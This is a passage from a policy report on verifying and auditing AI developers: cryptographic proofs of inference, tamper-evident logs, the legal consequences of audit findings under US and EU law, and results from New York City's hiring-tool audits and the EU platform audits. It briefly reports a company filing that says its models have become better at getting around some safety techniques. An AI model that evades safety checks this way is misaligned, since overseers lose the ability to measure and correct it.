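A zero-knowledge proof of inference removes the need to trust a chip maker. The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights, which works like a hash. It then produces a mathematical proof that those weights generated a given answer from a given prompt. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

Until recently this was too slow for ordinary use. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), proving one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters took close to 15 minutes. In November 2026 Anthropic and outside collaborators released FlashProve (*Progress on provable inference for large language models*, 2026). It works on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for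 MoE models*, reports a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one GPU. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check. The method needs 72 to 94 times as much GPU capacity as normal use of the model, while protected hardware needs a few percent extra.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a rival system that proves a 4,096-token request on a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents. This takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Solberg points out that a FlashProve proof by default checks only one token, the most likely next one. It also doesn't check the random choices models usually make between words, and a reply that someone cut short passes as a complete one. Sable covers the whole reply, but it isn't zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model, so Sable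 suits models whose weights are already public.

Both systems prove that answers came from a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. Sable's version gave the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. An auditor would therefore have to test the whole-number version, and the developer would have to serve it.

If the developer did so, the auditor could demand proofs for a random sample of answers instead of all of them. If 5% of answers secretly came from a cheaper model, a sample of 59 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. At Sable's price, the 59 proofs would cost less than $4. The auditor would need to collect the answers from customers, because the developer could leave the substituted ones out of its log.

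Hidden system prompts are harder to cover in a signed statement. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a method meant to prove which hidden prompt, numerical precision and reasoning budget a company used, without revealing the prompt. The main demonstration so far used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and one proof took 450 seconds on a GPU.

### Logs as evidence in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically (Article 12), and it requires providers and the organisations that use the systems to keep the logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26). It does not require hash chains, signatures or outside timestamps for these logs, so a provider could comply with a database that its administrators can edit without leaving a trace.

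A court may still accept such a log, but the other side can point out that the company had the means and a motive to change it. The company would then need other support, such as backups or testimony from the staff who ran the database. The lack of protection can also hurt the company's opponent. For example, a job applicant who suspects that an employer deleted a record from its hiring tool has little chance of proving it if deletions leave no trace.

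Under the EU's rules on electronic identification and trust services, a timestamp from an approved ("qualified") provider already carries a legal presumption that the date is accurate and the data unchanged, so an opponent has to prove otherwise. A company could gain this advantage at little cost by having such a provider timestamp the latest hash of its log every week.

An unaltered log can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander summarize this as "integrity is not coverage" and describe a verification service that hashed the contents of 3,413 public web addresses. The service had to exclude 82 because it might have read only part of their contents. In 74 of those cases, it had stopped exactly at the software's limit of 8,388,608 bytes, so the hashes were correct but covered only the beginning of each file. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that every important record state whether the observation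 finished, what population it came from, and what was left out and why. For the developer's log, that population should be all 310 changes that reached users, not just the 240 updates.

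## What audits change in the developer's legal position

Suppose an auditor compares the complete log with the test records and finds that 20 of the 240 updates were released without testing. The developer may owe a fine. Its claim that every update passed is also false, and regulators, government customers or shareholders may be able to take action over that claim. If the model later contributes to an injury, the audit report will probably become evidence in the lawsuit, and it could help either side.

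### Fines and the gain from a breach

The Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists failures to publish or report, false statements and breaches of the developer's own framework among the violations. A critical audit report is not itself a violation, and a developer that publishes one on time has met its audit duty, but the attorney general can use the report to identify possible violations.

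Private citizens cannot sue under the act, but the Illinois General Assembly left other remedies intact, so an injured person can still sue the developer for negligence.

The act does not explain how to count violations. The maximum fine is $1 million if the 20 untested updates count as one violation, but it could be $58 million ($1 million plus 19 × $3 million) if they count as 20. It is also unclear whether a "subsequent" violation must follow an earlier court judgment.

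The federal FRONTIER bill would cap penalties at $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. The cap would be $10 million a day for breaching an emergency order, and a willful breach would be a crime. The US attorney general and any state attorney general who opted in could enforce the audit rules.

Under Article 99 of the EU's AI Act, a provider that breaches its duties for a high-risk system faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Giving misleading answers to a notified body or an authority carries a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1%. Small companies pay at most the lower of the two amounts. Article 101 sets the same ceiling of €15 million or 3% for developers of general-purpose models.

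Whether such fines deter anyone depends on a condition that the economist Gary Becker made famous in 1968:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the breach

"Detection" here has to include the chance that an official brings a case and wins it. Suppose a developer skips its misuse tests, releases a major update a week early and earns 1% more revenue that week. Ignoring costs, the gain is about $96,000 for a company at Illinois's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. For a company with Anthropic's revenue, which was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), the gain would be about $12.9 million.

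The table gives the chance of paying the maximum fine above which the breach stops being worthwhile:

| Maximum fine | Company earning $500 million a year | Company earning $16.8 billion a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, first violation ($1 million) | 9.6% | Even certainty is not enough |
| Illinois, later violation ($3 million) | 3.2% | Even certainty is not enough |
| FRONTIER bill, one violation lasting 30 days ($30 million) | 0.3% | 43% |
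| EU, 3% of annual turnover | 0.6% | 0.6% |

An audit raises the chance of detection. A random sample of 59 of the 240 updates has about a 25% chance of including a particular untested one. If the attorney general then won the maximum fine half the time, the developer's expected loss would be about $123,000, slightly more than the smaller company's gain. Checking all 240 updates against their test records would reveal the missing test almost every time and raise the expected loss to about $500,000.

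No audit can make the Illinois fine deter the larger company, which earns $1 million in about eight minutes. Counting violations separately does not help much, because twenty such early releases would earn the company about $258 million, while the maximum fine would be $58 million.

The EU's percentage works equally well at both sizes, but it applies to the previous financial year's turnover, so it lags behind a fast-growing company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026) puts Anthropic's first-half revenue at $16.286 billion, and the company took in more than that in the third quarter alone. Courts and regulators rarely impose the maximum, so the real thresholds are higher than those in the table.

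The condition leaves out losses that may matter more to a large company than the fine, such as customers who leave after reading the report. It also assumes that somebody weighs the gain against the risk, but many of the 20 updates may have gone out untested through carelessness. Still, it suggests that Illinois's fines are too small to discipline the companies the act was mainly written for.

### False statements to the public and to government customers

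A developer accused of breaking Illinois's ban on false safety statements has a defence only if it acted in good faith and the statement was reasonable, and an audit affects what counts as reasonable.

In January, the chief executive might say that every update passed, relying on a release dashboard that has always been accurate. The statement is false, but the defence may well apply. In March, the auditor reports the 20 untested updates. If the chief executive repeats the claim in April, the defence almost certainly no longer applies. A developer that relied on a clean audit can more easily defend a claim that later proves wrong, unless it misled the auditor. The ban covers more than public statements, so lying to the auditor about compliance would probably breach it too.

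The Illinois act bans every frontier developer from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but the clause that sets the fines names only large developers. A smaller developer could apparently break the ban without paying anything under the act. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that California and New York have similar bans with a good-faith exemption.

Federal consumer-protection law has no good-faith exception. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices, and the Commission (FTC) needs to show only that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised its AI-writing detector as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text. The order required Workado to have reliable evidence for future claims but imposed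 no fine. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, only for violating an order issued afterward. State attorneys general can sue under similar state laws, and in many states consumers can too.

An AI developer could break these laws with a literally true statement. "Our model passed an independent safety audit" suggests to most people that an outsider found the model safe. If the auditor checked only whether the developer had followed its own framework, the FTC could argue that the statement is misleading.

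The sums are larger for companies that sell to the US government. Under the False Claims Act, a supplier that knowingly submits a false claim for payment owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money, so the government does not have to discover the fraud itself.

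Suppose a federal contract requires misuse tests before each release. The developer reads the auditor's finding about the 20 updates, tells the agency nothing and sends invoices for $20 million. If a court treated the whole amount as the government's loss, the developer would owe three times that amount, $60 million, before penalties. But the developer would be liable only if the breach mattered to the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court said that full payment by the government despite knowing of a violation is strong evidence that the violation was not material. A developer therefore has a good reason to send the agency the audit report promptly.

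The Justice Department has applied the False Claims Act to software security. In 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies machines with security weaknesses while claiming to meet security standards. The department maintained that the claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into a machine. By the same reasoning, it could pursue an AI developer for skipping misuse tests even if no misuse had occurred, but because Illumina settled, no court ruled on the argument.

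### Safety claims in a stock-market filing

When a developer sells shares to the public, investors can sue over its safety claims if the share price falls. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October ahead of its stock-market listing, is subject to Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. That section lets investors recover losses from the company if the filing contained a false statement of material fact or omitted a fact needed to keep it from misleading them. They do not have to prove that anyone at the company meant to deceive them.

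Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risk factors in the roughly 300-page filing. Anthropic warns there that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also says that its models do a growing share of its safety research, which misaligned behavior could undermine, and that the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques. Its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

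Such warnings mostly protect the company, because investors who were told about a danger cannot easily complain that the company hid it. But a warning that something "may" happen can mislead investors if it already has. In 2018 Google's lawyers warned senior executives in a memo about a software bug that had exposed users' private data. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed a shareholder lawsuit over this to proceed, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

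An audit report could have the same effect as that memo. If an auditor told a developer in March that its tests no longer measured alignment reliably, a June filing saying that its ability to measure alignment "may decline" would be risky. Phrasing the statement as an opinion would not fully protect the developer. Under *Omnicare* (2015), a company can be liable for a sincere opinion if it omits facts about the basis for that opinion and the omission makes the statement misleading. For example, "We believe our safeguards are effective" could mislead investors if the company has an unpublished report to the contrary.

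Damages can be much larger than any state fine. If a developer sold $10 billion of shares and they fell by 10% after a false safety claim came to light, it could owe up to $1 billion, less any part of the fall it proved had another cause. For the largest listed developers, shareholder suits are therefore a more serious threat than action by the Illinois attorney general. The money would go to investors, not to anyone the model had harmed, and the company would owe nothing under section 11 for a safety failure that left the share price unchanged.

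### How California's safe harbour disappeared

Injured people usually have to prove that the developer was careless. California's SB 813 makes an audit of the system to a standard identified under the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case, in the text that GovBuddy reproduces. A jury can count the audit in the developer's favor and still find the developer negligent. Failing to meet one of the standards does not by itself make a developer liable.

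The bill began with a far stronger rule. In March 2025 it gave anyone sued over an AI system a complete defence to claims for injury or property damage if an approved private body had certified the system at the time, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield". Lawmakers removed it in stages:

- In April 2025 the bill's sponsor in the Senate, Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. It no longer covered businesses that merely used the system.
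- In May the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described the bill in those terms and warned of costs to the courts. The bill then stalled in that committee, as records from Plural Policy show.
- By January 2026, when California's Office of Senate Floor Analyses summarised an amended version, the list of the bill's provisions no longer included any presumption.
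- In July 2026 McNerney accepted the present wording as one of a set of amendments in the Assembly, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

The April compromise may already have removed most of the protection, because the injured person in a negligence case has to prove carelessness anyway, and contrary evidence would have been enough to overcome the presumption. The final rule mostly restates what courts do without it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court treated following the industry's standard as evidence of care, but not as conclusive. It held tugboat owners liable for lacking radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though few others in the industry supplied them.

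Supporters of a safe harbour argue that developers need a reward for agreeing to a voluntary audit. A developer that agrees pays for the work and creates a record that an opponent may use against it, while a rival that declines avoids both. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, presented the scheme as a way to align business incentives with safety. The supporters' argument gained some force after the safe harbour was removed from the bill, because the trade group TechNet then complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives". Pillsbury adds that a safe harbour would reduce legal uncertainty, which matters to developers who cannot predict what a jury will consider reasonable.

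The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) contains the main arguments against protecting developers of certified systems from liability. It describes a company that notices serious faults in a certified self-driving system, puts the cars on the road anyway and kills a pedestrian. Under the original bill, the family could not have recovered from the company or the developer. A business using a certified system would also have had a reason not to look for dangers, because knowing about them might make any harm look intentional. The committee also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards, and Fathom itself hoped to become a certifier.

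Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, argued that a developer can already tell a court it met a certifier's standards if those standards are good, and that an injured person should not lose a case because of poor ones. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* also urged lawmakers not to create expectations too early about who certifies that developers are making a good-faith effort.

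Existing safe harbours suggest that the legal protection a developer gets from an audit should depend on how thorough the audit is. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme follows a recognised standard. Federal law gives makers of high-risk medical devices stronger protection. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that approval by the Food and Drug Administration blocks many injury claims under state law, and noted that the agency spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application. No AI audit yet has standards or a track record that would justify comparable protection. Narrower protection might be reasonable for a specific risk that an auditor had tested thoroughly, provided that it ended as soon as the developer learned of a fault.

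### Europe's presumption of defect

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes lawsuits easier for injured people. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless, but the injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them.

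A court must presume that the product was defective if the injured person shows that it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The same presumption applies if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.

Suppose an AI tool reads medical scans, and EU law requires its maker to test it on the kinds of patients it is meant for. A notified body reports that the maker tested it only on adults, and the tool then misses a child's tumour. The family can use the report to show that the maker breached the testing requirement, and the court will then presume that the tool was defective. If the injury is typical of such a defect, the court will also presume that the defect caused it. The maker can rebut both presumptions, for instance by proving that the tool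 is just as accurate for children.

A failed audit can help an injured person more than a passed audit helps the developer, because courts consider safety rules when deciding whether a product is defective but do not presume that a certified product is safe.

The AI Act's duties for most high-risk AI systems begin only in December 2027, so the presumption will not reach those systems immediately. Until then, claimants will have to rely on other safety rules, such as those for medical devices. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, so a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool cannot use it to claim lost wages. A late form or a missing signature may be too remote from the injury to trigger the presumption.

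American plaintiffs could try a similar argument. Illinois courts treat a violation of a safety statute as evidence of negligence, and a developer that violates its published framework also violates the Illinois act. A court might accept the violation as evidence of negligence, or it might give little weight to a promise that the developer wrote itself and could have left out.

### The audit report as proof of knowledge

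An audit report also establishes when the developer learned of a problem. Suppose an auditor reports in March that the misuse filter fails in one language. If the developer repairs it in April, the report is evidence that the company looks for faults and fixes them. If the developer does nothing, and a criminal uses the gap in September, the victim's lawyer can show that the developer had known for six months. The victim still has to prove that a repair would have prevented the harm.

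An ignored warning can also lead to punitive damages, which go beyond compensation for the victim's loss. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a California court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a Ford Pinto fire. The evidence included Ford's own crash tests, which had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and the low cost of fixing it.

A developer that wants the auditor's findings without creating this evidence might claim legal privilege, which protects confidential requests for legal advice and, to a lesser extent, documents prepared for a lawsuit. The claim is weak for a compulsory audit, because the law requires the report whether or not anyone expects to be sued. In *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), the Supreme Court refused to protect an accounting firm's working papers from the tax authorities because an independent auditor acts as a "public watchdog". Unlike a lawyer,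 the auditor owes its loyalty to the company's creditors, its shareholders and the investing public, and must stay wholly independent of the client.

Hiring the expert through a law firm does not always keep the expert's report private. After a data breach in 2019, the bank Capital One hired the security company Mandiant this way. A court still ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report, partly because the bank would have commissioned much the same report for business reasons. The developer could probably keep its lawyers' advice about an AI audit private, but not the underlying facts, and emailing the test log for update 147 to a lawyer would not make the log private.

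Redacting a finding hides it from the public but not necessarily from a court. The Illinois exemption from public-records requests, which also covers working papers that reach state officials, does not stop a judge from ordering the developer to produce its own full copy under a confidentiality order. The developer cannot lawfully destroy that copy, because the act requires it to keep the report for years. Redaction can still protect the developer in practice, because an injured person who never learns of the finding may never sue.

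The easiest way for a developer to avoid a damaging record is to keep the audit's findings vague. A plaintiff could make good use of "Twenty of 240 updates had no misuse test" but could prove almost nothing with "the release process offers opportunities for improvement." Because the Illinois act leaves "material" undefined, a developer can press its auditor for softer wording. Similarly, in computer security, Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023) that lawyers often tell investigators of data breaches to leave recommendations out of their reports, or to write no report at all. The companies then find it harder to learn from the breach.

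One remedy is to specify the report's contents in more detail. If every auditor had to state how many releases it examined, how many lacked a test and which findings from last year remained open, neither side could easily replace the numbers with general remarks. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, also proposes that an independent evaluator publish its view of whether redactions were appropriate and whether they hid anything material. Confidentiality rules would protect trade secrets and security but would generally not stop the evaluator from criticising the developer.

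Lawmakers could also reduce penalties for developers that report and fix the violations an audit finds. The US Environmental Protection Agency waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own voluntary audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60 days. The agency can still take back whatever the company gained from the violation. The waiver doesn't cover violations found through legally required monitoring, so lawmakers would need to modify it for compulsory AI audits. Article 99 of the EU's AI Act already requires authorities to consider whether a company reported its own breach and what it did to limit the harm.

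A more radical remedy would keep audit reports out of injury lawsuits. Federal law does this for the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports, so that investigators can state the cause of a plane crash without deciding who pays for it. Victims can still use the factual evidence that investigators collect. An AI law could similarly protect the auditor's recommendations but leave the test results, dates and logs open to the court. Protecting the whole report would go too far, because the developer holds nearly all the other evidence.

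## What mandatory AI audits have shown so far

New York City and the European Union have required outside audits of automated systems since 2023, and the results are the main public evidence on how such mandates work in practice. New York's Local Law 144 covers software that screens job applicants. The EU's Digital Services Act covers the largest online platforms and search engines, which use AI to recommend, rank and remove content. Neither law was written for catastrophic risks, so the results are only a rough guide to what Illinois's audits will find from 2028.

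### New York City's test for hiring tools

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the audit on their website and tell applicants that they use the tool.

The auditor counts how many people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two went through the tool, and how many the tool selected. It then calculates an impact ratio for each group:

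impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 30% of one group and 50% of the most selected group, the first group's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6. For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.6 can post that figure and keep using the tool. Federal agencies have generally regarded a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but this "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and the law does not adopt it. The city instead expected publicity to lead applicants to avoid biased tools and employers to look for fairer ones.

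### Why a missing audit proves nothing

*Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, tested how much of this information applicants could find. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, Wright and colleagues counted 18 employers with an audit report and 13 with a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted a report.

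The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a software score 51% of the weight and an interview 49% needs an audit, while one that uses the same software but weights the two equally does not. Outsiders cannot see these weights, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies.

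An employer with no report on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool is exempt, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have an audit it does not want to publish. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance." Outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot work out what share do not, because they don't know how many employers the law covers.

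The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the search came only months after enforcement began. But a longer search had similar results. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over about 18 months looking for audits. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, counting each tool and type of job separately. The reports covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap does not show how many companies are evading it.

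Some employers seem to have withheld audits. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Another employer took down its report before the students began their search. An archived copy showed impact ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas.

Withholding a bad audit can cost an employer less than publishing it. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. Posting an impact ratio of 0.6 doesn't violate Local Law 144, but it gives rejected applicants useful evidence for a lawsuit. Federal agencies have been less of a threat since April 2025, when the president ordered them to give such cases low priority, but applicants can still sue.

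### What the published audits measured

Three-quarters of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues examined used historical data, meaning records of how the tool had treated real people. Another 16% used test data, which the law allows when there are too few real records, and 9% did not make clear which they used.

The law does not specify what test data should look like, and some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores tend to look fair however biased the real tool is, so such an audit cannot show whether the tool is biased. In another case, the test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group.

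An auditor using historical data may combine records from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that contains little or none of its own data. Gerchick and colleagues found that reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all on tools from the vendor HireVue, probably used the same underlying results. This may be lawful, but such results don't show whether any one of these companies treats applicants fairly, because employers set their own cut-off scores.

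The median test also ignores the employer's cut-off for interviews. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and 260 of the men and 240 of the women score above the median. The women's impact ratio is 0.48 ÷ 0.52 = 0.92, which looks good. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and 70 of those are men, then 14% of the men and 6% of the women get interviews. The women's impact ratio for interviews, which is the one that matters to applicants, is only 0.43, and the law does not require anyone to calculate it.

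In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the auditor left those people out of the ratios. In several audits, they far outnumbered the applicants whose details were known. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest selection rates that a group could have had. If *s* of a group's *n* known members were selected, and *x* applicants are unknown, the limits are:

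s ÷ (n + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

For example, a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the reported ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9. Another 50 applicants do not state their sex. If all 50 are women and the tool rejects them all, it selects 45 of 150 women, or 30%, and the ratio falls to 0.6. If it selects them all instead, the women's rate is 63%, compared with 50% for men.

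By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, because the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. The figure fell to 28% when Gerchick and colleagues assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others. Auditors could narrow the range by reporting how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected, which they can count without knowing anyone's race or sex.

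Even the reported figures were not all good. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had a ratio below 0.8. These low ratios appeared only in comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. In a smaller, earlier sample, Wright and colleagues found only nine of 386 ratios below 0.8. The results differ partly because an audit can contain dozens of ratios, and a single one below 0.8 is enough to include it in the 53%.

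Auditors also calculated the ratios inconsistently. The law divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained at least one that did. This usually happened because the auditor had excluded some groups when choosing the comparison group. The city's rules also let auditors omit ratios for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often removed Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results.

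Other omissions made the reports hard to use. The law requires employers to disclose when they first used the tool, but Gerchick and colleagues could not find that date for 86% of the audits. They also could not tell which jobs the tool was for in 62% of the audits, though the law does not require employers to disclose this. Without a version number, a reader who sees a ratio rise from 0.7 to 0.9 in a year can't tell whether the vendor improved the tool, replaced it or supplied different data.

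Companies still advertised the results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of bias, but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", in some cases without demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that firm in which a tool had failed.

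### How the city enforced its law

New York City assigned enforcement to its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which mostly handles issues like unpaid wages and deceptive sales. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for that. She said it had received few complaints and would continue its "education-first approach".

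A lack of complaints is weak evidence that employers are complying. A rejected applicant may not know that the employer used software, let alone that the employer should have had it audited. Applicants who did know had trouble reporting it, the New York State Comptroller found in an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

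The Comptroller's December 2025 report called the enforcement system "ineffective". The department had reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had the expertise the department lacked.

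These 17 potential violations are unproven, and several may come from one company. But the comparison probably understates the problem, because the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit. Neither review covered employers that had published nothing.

Wright and colleagues read the law as giving the department no power to investigate without a complaint, while the Comptroller concluded that it could look for violations on its own initiative and rarely did. The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which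 sells Local Law 144 audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account of the findings agrees with DLA Piper's.

The department has since become more aggressive in general. Samuel Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over in early 2026, and the city is paying for 181 more positions by 2029. In May he told the council about roughly a dozen cases against delivery apps, restaurants, employment agencies and others, but did not mention Local Law 144 (*Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, 2026). In an October speech on AI, he emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies in November to list the automated hiring tools they use, since algorithmic decisions are among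 the department's priorities. Employers may therefore face a greater risk of penalties, but after more than three years the law still lacks a prominent case showing what a violation costs.

### The EU's audits of large platforms

The European Commission, rather than the companies themselves, decides who is subject to the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act. It names each platform and search engine that has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In 2025, an EU court rejected Zalando's and Amazon's challenges to their designations. Because the companies are named, the public can tell when one of them has failed to publish a required audit.

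Under Article 37 of the act, each of these companies must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers all of the company's duties under the relevant chapter, such as handling reports of illegal content, offering a feed that does not rely on profiling, keeping a public database of advertisements and assessing "systemic risks", including risks to elections and children. It also covers any codes of conduct the company has signed under the act. The auditor is entitled to data, access to the premises and answers to its questions. It must not have sold the company related consulting services in the previous 12 months, and it cannot audit the company for more than ten consecutive years.

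The auditor reaches one of three conclusions on each duty:

- Positive: the company complied.
- Positive with comments: the company complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks about how the company measures compliance.
- Negative: the company did not comply.

The auditor must reach reasonable assurance, not just limited assurance. It then combines its conclusions into an overall opinion, which is negative if any one conclusion is negative. A platform that breaches one duty therefore gets the same overall opinion as a platform that breaches twenty. This makes it hard for a company to hide a failure among good results, but it also makes the number of negative opinions a poor measure of how well platforms behave, so readers have to check the conclusion for each duty.

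The first reports appeared in late November 2024, and several ended in a negative overall opinion. The largest platforms mostly hired big accounting and consulting firms. EY audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. The foundation that runs Wikipedia chose Holistic AI, a specialist firm that also produced about a fifth of the New York reports in Gerchick and colleagues' sample.

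A company that receives an audit opinion that is not fully positive has one month to adopt a written plan. It must state what it will do about each of the auditor's recommendations, or explain why it refuses and what it will do instead. The company then publishes the plan with the audit. New York's law has no similar requirement, so an employer there can post the same poor ratio every year without comment. However, the company writes the plan itself, and the next year's audit is often the first outside check on whether its changes worked.

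The effect of the audits themselves is hard to isolate because the Commission was investigating several of the same platforms at the same time. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for misleading users with its blue checkmarks, keeping an inadequate advertising database and obstructing researchers' access to data. It had opened that case in December 2023, before any of the first audits were complete. The same day it fined X, the Commission settled a case against TikTok by accepting binding promises to improve the platform's advertising database. In both cases the Commission, which has its own investigators and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, did not need an auditor to find the problem.

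Researchers have criticised the audits' criteria more than their scope. An auditor can easily check whether an advertising database exists and contains the required fields. Article 35, however, requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks. Nobody has defined, for example, how much a platform must reduce the harm its recommendations do to teenagers before its measures count as effective. Under the Commission's audit rules, the company gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor can criticise these benchmarks, but without an agreed alternative, the auditor may mainly check that the company followed its own process.

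Daphne Keller, a platform-law specialist at Stanford University, argued in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* (2024) that audits push platforms to turn decisions about speech into standard steps that they can count and document, whether or not users are better off. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt had warned in *Taming the Few* (2021), before the act was final, that a market with so few clients would give the platforms a great deal of influence over their auditors.

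The EU's publication rules are stronger than Illinois's. Platforms may remove confidential or security-sensitive passages from the public version of an audit report, but they must send the Commission the complete report with their reasons for the cuts. In Illinois, a developer might be able to keep such passages from the regulator by redacting them.

### What later audit laws could do differently

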